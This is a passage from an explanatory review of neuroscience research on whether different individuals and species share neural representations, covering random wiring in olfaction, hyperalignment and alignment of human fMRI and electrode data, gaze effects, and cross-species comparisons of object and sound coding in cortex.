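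The organization of early visual cortex changes more in blindness. Bedny and colleagues found in 2011 that parts of it respond to spoken language in people blind from birth, and Bedny later argued that areas of human cortex are capable of very different functions at birth. Makin and Krakauer reject this, arguing that much of the cortex receives input from several senses in everybody and that losing one sense strengthens existing connections. On either view, blind and sighted people can share a coarse arrangement of categories in one part of the cortex while neighbouring parts function differently in the two groups.

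### When chance does the wiring

Researchers can use smell to study what happens when two brains do not share a wiring plan. In a fruit fly, each type of smell receptor sends signals to its own *glomerulus*, a small ball of nerve endings. There are about 50 glomeruli, and they lie in the same places in every fly. Flies learn which odours to approach in the next stage, the mushroom body. It has about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain, and each cell receives input from around seven glomeruli.

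Caron and colleagues (2013) traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells and found no rule behind the combinations. Some glomeruli supplied more inputs than others, but knowing some of a cell's inputs did not help to predict the rest. Seven glomeruli out of 50 can combine in about 100 million ways. If all the combinations were equally likely, two flies would probably not have a single Kenyon cell with the same set of inputs. Zheng and colleagues (2022) later used electron microscopy to trace far more connections in one fly, and found that inputs for food odours meet on the same cells more often than expected by chance. So the wiring isn't perfectly random, but much of it seems to differ from fly to fly.

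In mammals, the equivalent glomeruli are in the olfactory bulb, which sends signals to the piriform cortex. Neurons in the piriform cortex also appear to sample glomeruli more or less at random. Schaffer and colleagues (2018) asked how two individuals, or the two halves of one brain, could then agree about which odours are alike. Their answer depends on a property of random projections.

Let x_g be the response of glomerulus *g* to one odour and y_g its response to another. Cortical neuron *i* adds up its inputs with weights W_ig:

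h_i(x) = Σ_g W_ig x_g

Suppose that the weights are independent random numbers with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Multiply each neuron's responses to the two odours and average over all *N* neurons. Products that involve two different glomeruli are as often positive as negative, so they cancel out, and only the products for the same glomerulus remain:

(1/N) Σ_i h_i(x) h_i(y) ≈ σ² Σ_g x_g y_g

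The right-hand side doesn't contain the weights, so two animals with completely different wiring will have nearly the same inner products, and therefore nearly the same distances between odours, as long as their glomeruli respond alike. Comparing their neurons one to one would show nothing in common, but representational similarity analysis would give a score close to 1.

Real neurons fire only when their input exceeds a threshold, which distorts the distances between odours but keeps their order. Suppose that every odour activates 10% of the neurons and that the total input has a bell-shaped distribution. Two odours will share about 10% of their active neurons if their inputs are uncorrelated, and about 32% if their inputs have a correlation of 0.5. These figures depend on the threshold and the correlation, but not on which neuron receives input from which glomeruli.

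The approximation improves with the number of neurons because chance deviations shrink in proportion to 1/√N, from around 0.1 with 100 neurons to around 0.001 with a million. Schaffer and colleagues found that a model can tell odours apart or sort them into categories with far fewer neurons than the piriform cortex contains. It may need as many neurons as the cortex contains for two individuals to generalize consistently to new odours. Their imaging of mice also confirmed that correlations between odours carry over from the bulb to the cortex.

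Matching distances are therefore poor evidence that two brains have *learned* the same thing. In the model, the cortex has learned nothing. Random wiring passes on distances that already exist in the glomeruli, which individuals of one species share because they inherited the same receptors. The same could happen in vision, where any two networks that receive the same images through similar eyes will have partly similar geometries before training. A fair comparison must test whether two brains agree more than two random projections of the same input would.

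Pashkovski and colleagues (2020) chose odours by their measured chemical properties and imaged the responses of neurons in the mouse piriform cortex and of its inputs from the olfactory bulb. Chemically related odours evoked related patterns in both places, and the relations between odours were similar from mouse to mouse. But the cortex grouped related odours more tightly than the bulb did and changed some of the relations between pairs, and its responses matched perception better.

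Much of this change depended on connections among the piriform neurons, since blocking these connections made the cortical distances more like those of the bulb. Exposing mice to odours without any reward also altered the relations. The differences between the cortex and the bulb are therefore a better place to look for shared learning than the overall match. But laboratory mice grow up with much the same bedding, food and company, and the connections that group the odours may follow a rule that all the mice inherited. Raising genetically similar mice with different smells would help show how much of the shared grouping comes from experience.

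## Different people looking at the same pictures

People grow up in more varied surroundings than laboratory mice do. They see different faces, learn to read different scripts and spend their time differently. Similarities between their brains could still be inherited, but lasting differences would suggest that the abstractions people form depend on their particular experiences.

### The same moments of the same film

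The least demanding test is whether the same places in two brains become active at the same time. In 2004, Uri Hasson and colleagues scanned five people watching half an hour of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. Inter-subject correlation, the correlation between two people's recordings, would be near zero if the recordings were unrelated. On average, activity was clearly correlated between two viewers across nearly 30% of the cortical surface, including most of the visual areas. The researchers also picked out the moments when a face-selective region was most active, and found that the film was mostly showing faces then.

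Synchrony of this kind could come from coarse signals that cover large patches of cortex. Haxby and colleagues tested finer patterns with hyperalignment, which rotates each person's responses into a common space. Their 21 volunteers watched all of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*. The researchers computed the rotations from one half of the film and tested them on the other. A program compared one person's response to an 18-second segment with the other viewers' average responses to the same segment and to more than 1,000 other segments. A match counted as correct only if the same segment matched best.

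The volunteers also looked at still pictures. Ten saw seven categories of faces and objects (male, female, monkey and dog faces, shoes, chairs and houses), and the other 11 saw six animal species. The program had to identify the category from one person's brain activity after training on other people's. The rotations were still calculated from brain activity recorded during the film.

| Test | Guessing | Brains lined up by anatomy | Brains lined up by rotation | Program trained on the same person |
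|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | not possible |
| Faces and objects | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Animal species | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |

Matching brains by anatomy alone gives scores well above chance, so some of the pattern lies in the same place in everyone. Rotation roughly doubles the score for film segments. A rotation fitted to an adventure film also works for photographs of ducks and moths, so it must capture more than the film's peculiarities.

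People could still have some individual code even though the last two columns are almost equal. A program trained on nine or ten other people has much more data than one trained on a single person, and the extra data could make up for some real differences. For the film, the program also used the average of all the other viewers rather than comparing one viewer directly with another, and averaging largely cancels out personal quirks.

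The program's mistakes show how detailed the agreement between brains was. It rarely confused faces with objects, but it could not distinguish male faces from female ones, even when it had learned from the same person's brain. With the animals, it mostly confused those within the same group, whether insects, birds or primates.

The common space began with 1,000 dimensions, one for each voxel. Haxby and colleagues found that 35 combinations of these were enough to match the accuracy of all 1,000 in all three tests, and that accuracy kept rising until there were more than 20. But the number depends on the pictures. Twelve dimensions were enough for the faces and objects and nine for the animals, and neither set worked well for the other pictures or for the film. So 35 is the number needed for this film and these tests, and people might share many more dimensions.

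### Distances or patterns?

Electrodes inside the skull record brain activity more precisely than fMRI. *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in high order human visual cortex* (Lipman, Grossman and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 19 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Each electrode has several metal contacts, and each contact picks up the combined firing of many nearby neurons. Across all the patients, 140 contacts in ventral temporal cortex responded to pictures. Most patients did two of the three versions of the task, and contacts were counted separately for each version, giving a total of 244 in the analysis.

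The patients saw 50 to 60 pictures of things such as faces, houses, tools and animals, and pressed a button when a picture repeated. Contacts in similar places in two brains showed only a weak tendency to respond to similar pictures. The correlation between how far apart two contacts were and how similarly they responded was −0.27.

Lipman and colleagues then asked which kind of transformation best turns one patient's responses into another's. They tried the best one-to-one pairing of contacts, the best rotation, and the best linear formula of any kind. If the pairing works, two people have the same pattern of activity for each picture. If only the rotation works, their patterns differ, but the distances between pictures are the same. The researchers fitted each transformation to some of the pictures in a category, tested it on the rest, and scored it by the correlation between the transformed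 pattern and the other patient's real one.

Pairing gave scores slightly above zero in nine of the 12 combinations of category and picture set. Rotation gave markedly higher scores. The linear formula did best on the pictures used for fitting, which was guaranteed because a rotation is one kind of linear formula. On new pictures it did worse than rotation in nine of the 12 combinations. Lipman and colleagues conclude that distances between patterns are the code that people share.

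The comparison with the linear formula is weak evidence. Each category had only six to ten pictures, and some of those were reserved for testing. For a patient with four contacts, a linear formula requires fitting 16 numbers and a rotation only six, so the linear formula was likely to overfit even if it was the true relation between the two brains. Lipman and colleagues checked this with simulated data, varying the numbers of contacts and pictures, and report that the transformation they had built into the data always scored highest. This is reassuring, but nine out of 12 is a narrow margin.

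The score can also be high when two brains have nothing in common in how they distinguish one face from another. Suppose one patient's contacts respond to every face with roughly the pattern (5, 1, 3, 2), and another's with (1, 4, 2, 5). A rotation that turns the first pattern into the second will score well on a new face. Subtracting each patient's average response to faces would prevent this, but the formula Lipman and colleagues give doesn't include that step. Their result is therefore good evidence that the patterns differ from person to person, but weaker evidence that the distances between individual faces are the same.

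### How many dimensions people share

A larger set of pictures helps with both problems. Several research groups have used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed up to 10,000 photographs, most of them three times, in a powerful fMRI scanner. Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, used it to test how far the agreement between people extends beyond the strongest patterns of brain activity to weaker ones.

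Much like principal components analysis, their method sorts the brain's responses into dimensions, in order of how much variation between pictures each one accounts for. Each dimension is a weighted combination of voxels. For two people *X* and *Y*, the researchers used one group of photographs to find the rotation that lines up their dimensions, and other photographs to measure

r_k = C_k(X, Y) / √( C_k(X, X) × C_k(Y, Y) )

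Here C_k(X, Y) is how much the two people's responses vary together along dimension *k*. C_k(X, X) is the same measure for one person's responses to two viewings of the same photographs. The ratio is therefore 1 if all the reliable variation in the two people's responses is shared, however noisy the scanner. When the researchers shuffled the labels of the photographs, the shared variation averaged zero, as expected.

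Within one person, Gauthaman and colleagues found reliable responses across nearly four orders of magnitude, from the first dimension to almost the ten-thousandth. Between people, they could detect shared responses across slightly more than two orders of magnitude, or a few hundred dimensions. The second range is smaller partly because there were only 766 photographs that everyone had seen at least twice. The researchers expect that more photographs would reveal more shared dimensions.

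Even a few hundred is far more than earlier methods could detect. The amount of variation fell off roughly as

variance of dimension k ∝ k^(−1.6)

If that rule held exactly, the tenth dimension would have about a fortieth of the variance of the first, and the first ten would account for about four fifths of the total. Those few dominate an ordinary RSA score, and Gauthaman and colleagues confirmed that the score is sensitive to only a handful of dimensions. Aligning the brains by anatomy was not much better, revealing shared responses in only about the first ten dimensions.

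The first dimensions are broad gradients across the cortex, and later ones vary over shorter and shorter distances, down to the scanner's resolution of 1.8 millimetres. So people share the broad layout, but their fine patterns are arranged differently and match only after rotation. Lipman and colleagues found evidence of the same using electrodes.

Two people could have the same rate of decline and still represent pictures in unrelated ways, so the slope alone is not evidence of shared content. A region at the front of the brain, which is not mainly visual, had a similar slope with about a tenth of the signal. The evidence of agreement comes from r_k, which was high over many dimensions in all the pairs of people, though it fell gradually towards the later ones. Gauthaman and colleagues leave open whether this drop in agreement reflects real differences in how people see. They had to average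 the later dimensions in large groups to find a signal, so nobody can say what the three-hundredth dimension, for example, represents.

The same kind of shared spectrum appeared in a second fMRI dataset, of people looking at pictures of objects, and in electrode recordings from monkeys. A bank of Gabor filters could not fully account for the human results.

### Matching brains that saw different pictures

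These comparisons all rely on shared pictures. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues studied the same eight people but used, for each person, only photographs that none of the others had seen.

They first condensed each person's activity from about 85,000 voxels to 128 numbers. They gave more weight to voxels that responded consistently, and trained a small network to give similar outputs when a person saw the same photograph again and different outputs for different photographs. They trained on one brain at a time, without using an image-recognition network or any other person's data.

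They then ran their cluster-matching search for a rotation ten times for every pair of people, from different starting points. They chose the set of rotations that were most consistent with one another. Rotating Anna's space to Ben's and then Ben's to Carla's, for example, should give the same result as rotating directly from Anna's to Carla's. This check needs no information about what anybody saw.

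They then used, for the first time, photographs that all eight people had seen. For each of 515 photographs, they took one person's response, rotated it into another person's space and looked for the nearest response there. The table shows how often the nearest response was to the same photograph, averaged over all pairs of people.

| How the two brains were lined up | Right photograph ranked first |
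|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.2% |
| Compressed voxel responses, no alignment | 0.7% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein matching of the 128-number responses | 46.5% |
| Both brains mapped into an image-recognition network (best of three) | 48.0% |
| Rotation learned from different photographs | 78.0% |
| The same rotations, adjusted to fit one common space | 82.2% |
| Rotation learned from up to 485 shared photographs | 88.2% |
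| Flexible linear formula learned from the same shared photographs | 88.6% |

The right photograph ranked third or better in most of the remaining cases. Its average rank in the common space was 2.1 out of 515, compared with 258 expected from guessing.

Telling the computer which responses belong together raises the result only from 78% to 88%, so most of the information needed to line up two brains is already present in the distances between responses within each brain. If the responses formed just three or four isolated clusters, such as people, food and buildings, those distances would not be enough, because many rotations of the space would keep the clusters in place but scramble everything inside them.

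The last two rows bear on the question that Lipman and colleagues could not settle. This time, with hundreds of pictures to learn from, a formula that can stretch and squash the space did hardly any better than a pure rotation. This suggests that the two people's distances are similar, but Marcos-Manchón and colleagues caution that identifying photographs does not directly test whether the distances match.

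The researchers also used the alignment to predict one person's raw brain activity from another's. They trained a formula to predict a person's voxels from that person's own 128 numbers, then gave it another person's rotated numbers instead. The correlation between predicted and real activity averaged 0.35, about four fifths of the 0.43 achieved when the numbers came from the same person.

Some pairs of participants matched better than others. The first two participants were almost perfectly interchangeable, but each matched the fifth participant worst, with average ranks between 3.5 and 4.6. Noise is not an obvious explanation, because all three gave very consistent responses to repeated photographs. The third participant's responses were much less consistent, yet matched the first two with average ranks below 1.5. The fifth participant may represent photographs somewhat differently from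 the first two, or the search may have found a poorer rotation for those pairs. Results for each pair with shared training photographs would help to decide between these explanations.

How much do these results say about convergence? The eight people saw different photographs, but the design kept a great deal the same:

- **The source of the pictures.** All the photographs came from COCO, a collection that computer scientists assembled to train image-recognition programs. Each person therefore saw about the same mixture of animals, vehicles, meals and street scenes. The clusters would be harder to match if one person had seen only forests and another only kitchens.
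- **The scanner and the task.** Everyone lay in the same scanner, looked at the centre of the screen and tried to remember whether they had seen each picture before.
- **The recipe for the encoder.** The same kind of network, with the same training goal and settings, condensed every person's responses, which may account for some of the agreement.
- **Human anatomy.** All eight people had human eyes and a human visual cortex, and the encoder's input came from the same set of visual areas in each.

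The last item matters most for the question of learning. Even two randomly wired brains would agree to some extent, as in the model of smell. To find out how much of the 78% depends on learning, researchers would need to know how well the same method matches two random networks or two infants. It would also help to train each person's encoder with a different design and to compare people who grew up in very different places.

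### Where people look

In the Natural Scenes experiment, people kept their eyes on the centre of each picture. In ordinary life, people look around. Some look at faces sooner and for longer, while others are drawn to text.

Borovska and de Haas (2024), in *Individual gaze shapes diverging neural representations*, measured how differences in gaze affect the agreement between brains. In the scanner, 19 people watched the animated series *Shaun the Sheep*, sometimes looking wherever they liked and sometimes staring at the centre of the screen. On another day, they watched it while a camera tracked their eyes. For each of the 171 pairs of people, the researchers fitted a linear formula to predict one person's brain responses from the other's, and used it to identify which of several hundred snippets that person was watching. Guessing would have been right 0.24% of the time.

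| Region | Staring at the centre | Looking freely |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 45% | 24% |
| Inferior temporal cortex (IT) | 28% | 24% |

When people looked freely, both regions responded more strongly, but their responses were less similar from person to person. The drop in similarity in V1 is easy to explain, because receptive fields there are small and move with the eyes. If one viewer looks at a sheep and another at a farmer in the same picture, even neurons with identical receptive fields receive different input.

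Receptive fields are larger in IT than in V1, so a small shift of the eyes matters less there. In both regions, the further apart two people's gaze had been during eye tracking, the less alike their brain responses were when they looked freely in the scanner. Differences in how much two people tended to look at faces or text also predicted divergence in IT, but not in V1. The eye tracking and the scan took place on different days, so these differences reflect lasting habits rather than accidents of one viewing.

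Borovska and de Haas conclude that each person's gaze shapes their visual world. That fairly describes film watching, but it only weakly challenges convergence, because two people looking at different parts of the same screen receive different images. When participants kept their eyes still, agreement between them in V1 nearly doubled.

Looking habits might also permanently change IT, which this experiment was not designed to test. Someone who has looked at faces more than average since childhood has had different training data from someone who has not. To isolate the effect of current eye movements, the researchers adjusted for how well each pair agreed while staring at the centre, which would also have removed much of any permanent difference. A better test of this would be whether people with similar looking habits agree more than others do when everyone keeps their eyes still.

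### What people know

Experience can also change how people judge the pictures they see. In *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to arrange pictures of objects in a circle on a screen, placing the ones that looked most alike closest together. The pictures showed four examples from each of ten categories. The measurements came from arrangements of one category at a time, so broad categories could not produce a high score by themselves.

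People largely agreed on how similar the pictures were. Each person's table of distances had an average correlation of 0.69 with the mean of everyone else's, and individuals ranged from 0.54 to 0.81. Agreement was slightly lower for the most similar pairs of pictures (0.64) than for the least similar (0.72). Carelessness doesn't fully explain the remaining differences, because individual differences were stable over time in a separate group tested more than once. In the scanner, people also had to spot when a picture repeated exactly and when another from the same category followed it. Their mistakes matched their own arrangements more closely than they matched other people's.

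Brain activity reflected both the shared and the personal part of these judgements, but in different places. Activity in early visual cortex and the lateral occipital cortex, which responds to the shapes of objects, matched the average arrangement, but it matched a person's own arrangement no better than a stranger's. Activity in two areas further along the visual pathway matched a person's own arrangement better than a stranger's: the perirhinal cortex, on the inner side of the temporal lobe, and part of the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, which receives much of its input from the perirhinal cortex. These were also the only areas that still reflected people's judgements when the pictures looked very similar.

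Ferko and colleagues found no significant match between these two later areas and the average arrangement. The areas may still contain something shared that the experiment was too small to detect, because each person's own arrangement correlates strongly with the average, so an area that matches one should match the other at least a little. The direct comparison between people's own arrangements and other people's is more convincing.

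The researchers did not test where the personal differences come from, but an earlier experiment they discuss suggests that familiarity matters. In 2014, Ian Charest and colleagues showed people pictures of objects that had personal meaning for them, such as their own car or bicycle. Activity in IT reflected how each person judged the similarity of these familiar objects, beyond what people had in common, but did not do so for unfamiliar objects. The two experiments are consistent if IT represents new objects in much the same way in everyone but changes for the things a person knows well.

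Years of practice with a category can have a larger effect. In 2019, Jesse Gomez and colleagues scanned adults who had spent much of their childhood playing Pokémon on a small handheld screen. Pictures of Pokémon characters evoked a distinctive pattern in their ventral temporal cortex that did not appear in adults without this experience. The strongest responses were in a similar place in all the experienced players. Gomez and colleagues attributed this location to the players having always seen the characters as tiny images in the centre of their gaze. Arcaro and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the face patches of monkeys.

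Reading is a much more common example. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a brain area for it, but literate people have a region in the left ventral temporal cortex that responds strongly to written words. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues compared adults who could not read with adults who had learned as children or as adults. The region's response to writing increased with reading skill, even in those who learned as adults.

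Both cases support convergence but also show a limit to it. People who practise the same thing develop similar responses in similar places in the brain, even when no gene could have specified what they learned, as with the characters of a video game. People without the practice do not develop these responses, so a shared world is not enough if people attend to different parts of it. This fits the weaker version of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

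Some differences between people involve more than a single category or familiar object. In recordings of people watching films, personal patterns of brain activity, like shared ones, span a very large number of dimensions. Different ranges of dimensions reflect different aspects of how people respond, and together they predict differences in what viewers later remember of the film. Ordinary inter-subject correlation misses most of this detail.

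### How brains can agree and differ at once

A 78% success rate in picking one photograph out of 515 is compatible with large individual differences. Suppose each person's response to a photograph is a list of 128 independent numbers, with half of the variance shared and half personal. Two people's responses to the same photograph will then have a correlation of about 0.5, while their responses to two different photographs will have a correlation of about zero, give or take 0.09. The best of the 514 wrong photographs will usually reach only about 0.27 by chance, so picking the photograph with the highest correlation will identify the right one more than 99% of the time.

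Unlike in the example, a few dimensions of real responses vary much more than the rest. But the example still shows why identifying photographs is a lenient test of sameness. The shared part of the response only has to distinguish the right photograph from the alternatives, so two people could pass almost perfectly even if half of what their brains do with each picture differed.

The studies of individual differences have the opposite bias. Ferko and colleagues compared objects from the same category, where the differences that people's brains share are smallest and personal ones stand out most. Charest and colleagues chose objects that mattered to one person and not to others. So the two groups of results don't conflict. Photographs of a kitchen and a beach produce very different activity in everyone's brain, but whether one chair looks more like a second chair or a third depends partly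 on the viewer.

This roughly fits Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt hypothesis, which predicts that two people will agree on coarse distinctions and differ on fine ones. But the agreement is more than coarse, since it covers hundreds of dimensions and is detailed enough to identify single photographs. What people look at or have spent their time on explains many of the known differences. Nobody has yet shown that two people with similar experience and the same images on their retinas can have visual cortexes that organize the world in clearly different ways.

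### Where agreement weakens

In the recordings, agreement between people does not decline steadily from the eye onwards, though it should if low-level features are the most likely to be shared. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, divided each hemisphere of the eight Natural Scenes participants into 180 areas and used RSA to compare the participants area by area.

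Agreement was highest in the early areas, from V1 to V4. It was also high in two groups of later areas. One, on the underside of the brain towards the middle, responds to places and the layout of scenes. The other, on the side of the brain where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, responds to motion, bodies and people's actions. Agreement was weaker but still detectable in the prefrontal cortex. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla suggest that agreement there may reflect attention and the demands of the memory task as much as the picture itself.

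This map partly reflects differences in signal quality, but Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla report that a reliable signal was necessary for high agreement and did not guarantee it. The same areas stood out in two other brain-scan datasets, although these contained too few scenes and social situations to show the full organization.

Gauthaman and colleagues looked more closely at the early visual areas and found shared responses across many dimensions in V1, V2, V3 and V4. The rate of decline changed only slightly from one area to the next. These results show no sign that people share responses to edges but diverge as features become more complicated.

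The clearest loss of agreement in early vision comes from eye movements. This loss is greatest in V1, where agreement is otherwise among the strongest. The effect Borovska and de Haas measured was largely confined to visual areas at the back and underside of the brain, and within IT it was stronger towards the back. Personal judgements of similarity begin to matter at the other end of the pathway, in the perirhinal and entorhinal cortex, which combine an object's features into a whole and have close links to memory. Between these ends, most of the evidence for individual codes comes from objects and symbols that some people have had far more practice with than others.

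## Objects and sounds compared across species

Two people have the same kind of brain and use what they see in mostly the same ways. A macaque has less in common with a person, and a ferret has even less. All three have V1 neurons tuned to orientation, and comparisons of later stages show how much further the similarity extends.

### Textures and curves

Tree bark and gravel can contain edges of the same sizes and orientations in different combinations. To test whether a brain area responds to the combinations, experimenters make artificial textures with a computer model of V1 cells. As *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* explains, a program measures the model cells' responses to a photograph of a texture, then gradually adjusts random noise until the noise produces the same measurements. The result still looks like noise if the program matches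 only the amount of detail at each scale and orientation, but it often resembles the original texture if the program also matches how the responses of different cells vary together.

In 2013, Freeman and colleagues used textures and matched noise to compare macaques and people. Most neurons in the macaques' V2, the area after V1, responded more strongly to the textures than to the noise, but V1 neurons did not. fMRI scans of people showed a similar difference between the two areas. The strength of the V2 responses predicted how easily people could tell each texture from noise.

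This agreement may not require much learning. In *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs*, model V2 cells that just add up weighted signals from V1 also preferred the textures. Two species that inherited the same edge filters and connections from V1 to V2 could therefore easily share this feature.

V4 neurons are best known for responding to curves. Around 2000, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor showed macaques hundreds of simple silhouettes with different combinations of bulges, points and dents. A typical V4 neuron responded to one kind of curve at one position relative to the centre of the shape, such as a sharp point at the upper right, largely regardless of the rest of the outline. Pasupathy and Connor could reconstruct a shape's approximate outline from the responses of about a hundred neurons. Artificial networks also learn curve detectors.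 But the V4 recordings come from monkeys, and fMRI cannot show whether single cells in human V4 are tuned the same way.

### Ninety-two pictures

The best-known comparison of how humans and monkeys represent objects is *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008), which used 92 pictures of isolated objects, including faces, body parts, animals, plants and artefacts. The monkey data came from electrode recordings of 674 neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques. The experimenters could test only one or two neurons at a time and needed several months, according to *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex* (Tanaka, 2017). The human data came from fMRI scans of four people, using the 316 IT voxels that responded most strongly to pictures.

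Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared the species with representational similarity analysis, using the correlation distances for all 4,186 pairs of pictures. The table gives the results for all pairs and for subsets of them.

| Pairs of pictures | Correlation between monkey and human distances |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
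| Both of people (faces or bodies) | 0.66 |
| Both of other animals | 0.35 |
| Both faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| Both human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Both animal faces | 0.12 (not significant) |

The division between animate and inanimate things was the strongest in both species. A clustering program that had no information about categories split each set of responses along this line, then separated faces from bodies. The distances also correlated among animate things and among inanimate ones, so the division does not explain all of the agreement. But for pairs of inanimate objects, the monkey distances accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the human ones (a correlation of 0.20, squared), compared with 24% for all pairs. The correlation was higher among animate things, probably in large part because of the split between faces and bodies, since it was lower among faces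 alone.

Noise could explain some of this decline. Distances within a narrow group vary less, so measurement error matters more, and the study used only 12 human faces and 12 animal faces. The negative results for faces may therefore mean little. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did find one sign of a real difference, since human IT separated human faces more widely than monkey IT did. Monkey IT seemed to separate monkey and ape faces more widely than human IT did, but that difference was not significant. Each species may be better at distinguishing the faces it sees most or those that matter most to it.

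The animate-inanimate division was much weaker earlier in the visual pathway. Kriegeskorte and colleagues ranked all the distances from 0 to 100. In human IT, pairs that crossed the division were on average 36 points further apart than pairs that did not, but in early visual cortex the difference was at most 7 points. Models of V1 and of an intermediate stage did not produce the clusters either. IT therefore strengthens the same broad distinction in both species, but this is weak evidence that it had to, because macaques and people inherited IT from a common ancestor and both need to notice other animals.

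People's judgements also include distinctions that are less prominent in IT. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, asked people to judge how similar these objects were. The judgements reflected the broad groups that monkey and human IT share, but they also separated humans from other animals and artefacts from natural objects.

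### Animals or curved shapes?

Most animals are rounded and many artefacts have straight edges, so a neuron that appears to detect living things might only be responding to shape. *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex* (Bao, Tsao and colleagues, 2020), a study of macaques, makes this a serious possibility.

Bao and colleagues passed 1,224 images (51 objects from 24 viewpoints each) through AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They then used principal components analysis to reduce the network's activity for each image to 50 numbers, x₁ to x₅₀. A typical IT neuron's response was close to a weighted sum of these numbers:

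r = c + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

The weights define a direction, or *axis*, in a 50-dimensional space. The neuron fires faster the further an object lies along its axis, and it responds equally to objects that differ only in directions at right angles to it. Neuroscientists call this an *axis code*.

The first two dimensions of this space ran roughly from stubby objects to spiky ones and from animate to inanimate. Neurons with similar axes clustered in four networks, one for each combination. The known face patches belonged to the stubby, animate network, and the body patches to the spiky, animate one. The map appeared three times along IT, and neurons' responses depended less on viewpoint in the later copies. *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe* reports finding the four networks again in two other monkeys, although the networks did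 not account for some of the territory between them.

When Bao and colleagues recalculated the dimensions from a different set of 1,593 images, the second dimension separated curved shapes from straight-edged ones and no longer clearly separated animate from inanimate things. Silhouettes and meaningless "fake objects" also produced the four-part map when they had suitable shapes. The match that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found may therefore reflect shared sensitivity to shape as much as a shared category of living things. The two are also hard to separate in people. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2016) notes that visual features and category membership both contribute to responses in human IT.

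In work published in *Science* in April 2026, Varun Wadia, Doris Tsao and colleagues looked for an axis code in the human ventral temporal cortex, using electrodes that doctors had implanted in epilepsy patients. Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026) reports recordings of nearly 1,000 neurons from 16 patients, who viewed 500 images, while The Public's Radio's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* reports more than 700 neurons. According to *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, about 80% of the neurons that responded to pictures used an axis code. Ueli Rutishauser, a senior researcher on the project, says in Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) that it was very surprising how well the monkey model worked for humans.

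Two species can both use an axis code but have different axes. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded from larger groups of neurons in the ventral temporal cortex of epilepsy patients. In the fusiform gyrus, they found axis coding at more than 40% of the recording sites that responded to pictures. Of the sites with axis coding, 60% aligned most closely with a dimension from natural to artificial objects, 28% with animacy and 12% with the spiky-stubby dimension, which Cao and colleagues note was weaker than in monkeys.

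In 2023, Yargholi and Op de Beeck tested the spiky-stubby dimension by scanning people as they looked at pictures of faces and bodies, chosen so that category did not depend on whether the shape was stubby or spiky. The brain responses grouped the pictures by category but showed no organization by aspect ratio. This could reflect a real difference between species, or it could reflect the different images used in the monkey and human experiments, since Bao and colleagues had shown that the main dimensions can change with the images. According to *Mapping object space dimensions*, researchers still debate which dimensions organize human object vision.

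The same kind of description also works outside primates. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* found neurons with preferred directions in the AlexNet space in tree shrews, small mammals closely related to primates. Some of these neurons responded selectively to faces. However, a weighted sum of many network features is flexible enough to describe neurons that differ in other ways.

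### Sounds with the same statistics

Hearing is the clearest case in which two species' representations are similar at early stages of processing and differ at later ones. *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex* (Landemard, Bimbard and colleagues, 2021) compared cortical responses in ferrets with those of people who had heard the same sounds in an earlier experiment. The 36 ten-second natural sounds included speech, music and environmental noises. The ferrets also heard four ferret calls.

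Speech differs from the sound of rain in simple ways, such as its range of pitches, and in more complicated ones, such as having syllables. To separate the two, the researchers made synthetic versions of each sound that matched only its simpler properties. A program first measured how much energy the sound had in each band of frequencies, as the inner ear does. It then measured the sound's *modulations*, meaning how quickly the energy in a band rises and falls and how closely the peaks are spaced across frequencies, using filters that covered rates from 0.5 to 128 cycles per second and spacings from 0.25 to 8 cycles per octave. For the most closely matched version, the program made a new sound with the same distribution of all these measurements over the ten seconds.

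Synthetic speech made in this way has the frequencies and modulation rates of real speech but no recognizable syllables, and synthetic music has no melody. A patch of cortex that responds only to frequency and modulation should respond equally to the real and synthetic versions, while one that responds to syllables or melodies should respond more to the real ones.

Landemard and colleagues measured the difference with a normalized squared error. Let *x* be a voxel's responses to the natural sounds and *y* its responses to their synthetic versions, with a bar for the average over sounds:

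error = mean[ (x − y)² ] / ( mean[x²] + mean[y²] − 2 x̄ȳ )

The error is 0 if the two sets of responses are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. For example, if a voxel's response is 3 to speech and 1 to rain, but 2 and 1 to their synthetic versions, its error is 0.33.

In primary auditory cortex, the error was low in both species, at 0.08 in the example voxels the researchers chose from each. Outside the primary area, an example human voxel had an error of 0.67 because it responded much more strongly to real speech and music, while the ferret one had an error of 0.13. The error rose less steeply with distance from the primary area in every ferret than in any of the 12 people.

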